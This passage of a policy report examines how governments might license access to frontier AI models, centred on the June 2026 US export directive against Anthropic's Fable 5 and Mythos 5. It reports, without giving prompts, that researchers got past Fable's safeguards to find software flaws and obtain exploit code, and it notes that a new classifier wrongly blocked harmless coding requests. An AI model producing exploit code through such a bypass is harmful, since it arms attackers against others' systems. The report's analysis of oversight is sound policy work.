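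*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026), another individual's draft, argues that confirming the user and machine are genuine doesn't establish whether a particular output may leave that machine. Das proposes a final gate that checks permission for each release of sensitive model data and keeps a count of releases that nobody can reset. If the permission covers 100 releases, the gate should stop the 101st even if an attacker restores an old copy of the system. Das's trial version keeps its count in an ordinary database, without the hardware protection that would prevent such a reset.

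The draft also notes that no kind of receipt can reveal answers served without one. A provider could attach perfect receipts to the answers it shows a regulator and serve a favoured customer from a second server that issues none. To rule this out, the regulator would have to account for every machine that holds the model, which probably means inspecting the data centre.

Ansari reaches a similarly cautious conclusion in a survey of twenty mechanisms. Fifteen build on technology already in commercial use, but they are dependable only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited or moderate resources. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five, and was more pessimistic about the other two, both of which concerned verification.

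## Licences required by governments

A government can restrict a model by ordering the company to deny people access, without inspecting the company's filters or licence records. The US Commerce Department did this on 12 June 2026, when it required Anthropic to obtain an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

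### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June, Fable to the public and Mythos to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding on to officials.

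The US government's order to suspend access reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline for everyone.

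On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies. The approval letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), lists these organisations in an annex and exempts them from the licence requirement, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The letter did not mention Fable, so Mythos 5 became available again first, even though it has fewer safeguards. That makes sense if the government trusted a list of known users more than it trusted Fable's filter.

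OpenAI announced GPT‑5.6 Sol on the same day but, at the government's request, limited it to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had told the government which partners were taking part. Other accounts describe a stronger government role. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that the administration had approved roughly 20 customers, and Park, in *The Federal Gate*, quotes a staff memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government would approve access "customer by customer".

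Commerce lifted the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

### Why a nationality rule shut everyone out

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a French engineer working in Boston. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the export rules treat a person as foreign if they are neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and an organisation as foreign if it is incorporated elsewhere.

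To keep serving everyone else, Anthropic would have needed several kinds of record:

- for each individual user, proof of citizenship or permanent residence, such as a US passport or a green card (a driving licence proves neither)
- for each organisation, its country of incorporation and the status of every employee and contractor who could use the model
- for each program that calls the model, a list of the people who can send it requests or read its answers
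- a login that ties each request to the person whose documents Anthropic had checked.

The third item may be the hardest. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warns that the rule could extend to internal tools and autonomous agents that pass data to the model automatically. If an American firm builds Fable into its help desk, a Canadian employee who asks it a question may unknowingly be using a controlled model.

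Even Anthropic's current cybersecurity vetting would not fill these gaps, because it doesn't check every user's ID. A digital credential could let users prove their status without giving a name, but somebody would first have to check the documents of a very large number of people, since Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions.

The June 26 exemption named the approved organisations in an annex. Anthropic only had to check whether an account belonged to a listed organisation, which is an ordinary licence lookup, and did not need to know the nationality of anyone who worked there.

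### Whether export law reaches a hosted model

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports, effective immediately. Brian Egan explains in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* that Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Egan thought this letter's breadth was unprecedented because it covered every foreign national. He wrote before the letter became public and expected it to rely on a power to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

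The US Commerce Department cited two other powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

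The restriction on people inside the United States depends on the idea of a deemed export. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in its office, the law treats this as an export to China. Model weights fit the rule fairly well because they are the technology itself. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that customers never receive the weights of a hosted model. A control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including some researchers who might be needed to fix the jailbreak.

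To cover customers, Commerce has to treat access to the running model as a "release" of technology. Its own past positions make this difficult:

- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if the user receives no technology or source code.
- In a 2016 rule, it explained that merely having potential access to technology does not amount to a release.
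- The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

*Harvard Law Review* suggests that Commerce might answer that access to a model lets foreign developers distil it. This risk is real but a weak basis for the June order, because distillation takes a very large number of replies and the order barred foreign customers from asking even a single question. The object-code rule is a close precedent against this argument, because the possibility of laborious copying does not make object code a controlled release.

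Rozenshtein considers a narrower argument that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include certain tools for cyberattacks. Under this argument, a working exploit might require a licence but a translated letter would not, so the government would be controlling something close to a capability. However, Commerce placed its requirement on the two models and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone build.

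The worldwide scope is also hard to justify. The military-intelligence rule concerns users in listed countries, yet the order applied equally to a Canadian hospital. The law firm Mayer Brown called such a broad requirement on those grounds "without precedent", but accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual support to the concern about foreign intelligence services.

Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, and *Harvard Law Review* called the directive's legal backing novel and uncertain. The legal case against applying export controls to hosted access seems stronger. Commerce's own guidance supports it, and the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in January to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in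 Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce dropped the requirement a week later, so a court may never have to settle the question.

### The dispute over the evidence

The fullest public account of the government's reasons came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-leads the president's council on science and technology. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown officials a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks described the order as a reluctant last resort. Semafor reported that officials also thought some partners who already had access to Mythos were too closely linked to China. This concern reportedly involved a South Korean telecommunications company.

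Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed nothing that only Fable could produce. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT‑5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a jailbreak of this kind, companies could hardly release any new models.

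The company had an interest in that conclusion, but outside experts agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those of other public models. He said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis, ABC News reported. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes another researcher who read the findings and said Amazon's staff had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

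Officials may have been more worried about the gap in the filter than about the particular flaws Amazon found through it. A broad enough jailbreak of Fable would give the public everything Mythos can do, and the UK AI Security Institute's testers had already got some multi-step actions past the filter. But officials needed evidence that Amazon's method could be extended to more dangerous tasks, and neither Sacks's account nor the publicly quoted letters provide it. Without it, the order mostly restricted help that attackers could get from other models.

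Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Egan noted that the government had not explained why it singled out Anthropic. The restrictions on OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol two weeks later weaken the suspicion somewhat, because they show that officials were also worried about a rival's model. However, the government requested those restrictions rather than ordering them, as it had with Anthropic.

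On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the directive. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them by the same standard, what would persuade the department to lift the requirement, and who would decide. A company would need this basic information to comply with a licensing rule or appeal against it.

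### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick announced that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence. In return, the company had promised to watch for security problems and fix them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious use, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed:

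- It will give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the government and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

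Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique, but it flagged more of ordinary programmers' harmless coding and debugging requests. The classifier was much narrower than the order that prompted it, because it blocked one kind of behaviour and left the rest of the model available to people of every nationality.

The government kept some control over access after 30 June. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad, could have Mythos 5. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick had also reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

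### Release, users or a single capability

A state can require a licence for three things. It can license the release of a model, so that nobody may use it until officials approve it. It can license use by a class of people, such as foreign nationals or the customers on an approved list. Or it can license one capability, so that anyone may use the model for ordinary work but needs permission to develop exploits with it. The chip licences that Petrie proposed apply at an earlier stage, to computing power.

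| Measure | What it controls | How |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Release | Voluntary government review before release |
| Directive of 12 June | A class of people | Licence required for all foreign nationals |
| Letter of 26 June | A class of people | Exemption for named organisations and their staff |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol preview | A class of people | OpenAI limits access at the government's request |
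| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Release | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI and FRONTIER Acts (proposed) | Release | Government may block a dangerous model |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access | A capability | Anthropic and the government review applications together |

President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June, ten days before the directive. The order set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Developers take part voluntarily, and an opinion article, Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, notes that the White House had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The framework was unfinished when Commerce acted, so the government had no agreed test for a dangerous jailbreak and no established procedure for responding to one.

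Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI by early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act amounts to a full licensing regime, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

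Under a power to block, by contrast, a company may release its model unless the government objects. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes such a power in the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and give the government emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. As introduced in July, it would have required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

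None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft in September would have overridden them, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Release licensing would have to cover a model's weights together with a particular filter and a particular group of users. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, for example, have the same weights, so a regulator that approved only the weights would have approved both. This creates a technical difficulty because companies often change their filters, as Anthropic did with Fable's biology classifier in August. Requiring approval for every change would make companies slow to correct wrongful refusals and block new jailbreaks, but requiring none would let a company win approval with a strict filter and relax it afterwards. A regulator could perhaps let companies tighten a filter freely and review only changes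 that open up a restricted capability.

Licensing by nationality is easier to write into an order, but nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to comply selectively, the June rule would have let an American criminal use Fable but not a British hospital's security team. The rule might still deter a foreign intelligence service, although it could probably buy access to someone else's account or use a front company.

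The government's stated concern was about finding and exploiting flaws, so a licence for that capability alone would have fitted it best. The joint review for Specialized Access comes closest to such a licence, but it is part of a company's programme and covers only the highest tier. To run a similar scheme for every company, a regulator would have to define exploit development precisely enough for a classifier to recognise it, employ staff who could judge a penetration tester's credentials, and update the definition as open-weight models caught up.

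Rules elsewhere mostly take a different approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international regulation from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Under such rules, a developer explains how it manages dangerous capabilities but still decides who may use them.

### Whether the state should choose the users

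Reddie points out that leaving these decisions to AI companies makes them gatekeepers for strategically important technology, though their commercial incentives may not match the public's interests. A government may also know things about an applicant that no company can find out, such as whether a plausible testing firm is a front for a foreign intelligence service, so officials have good reason to help vet the people who test power grids.

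Officials who misuse the power to refuse access can do more damage than a company can, because a firm that Anthropic rejects can try OpenAI, while a firm that the government rejects may have no other legal source of the capability. In an essay shortly before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks, and called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. OpenAI accepted the restrictions on Sol as a short-term step but objected to making them the default, because they kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

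Foreign users have the least influence over such decisions. Semafor reported that European officials and other American allies were frustrated by their new dependence on Washington, and that many organisations outside the United States did not know when they would get access. The first institutions approved for Mythos 5 were American, so a foreign bank or hospital had to wait even if its security team would have passed Anthropic's own vetting.
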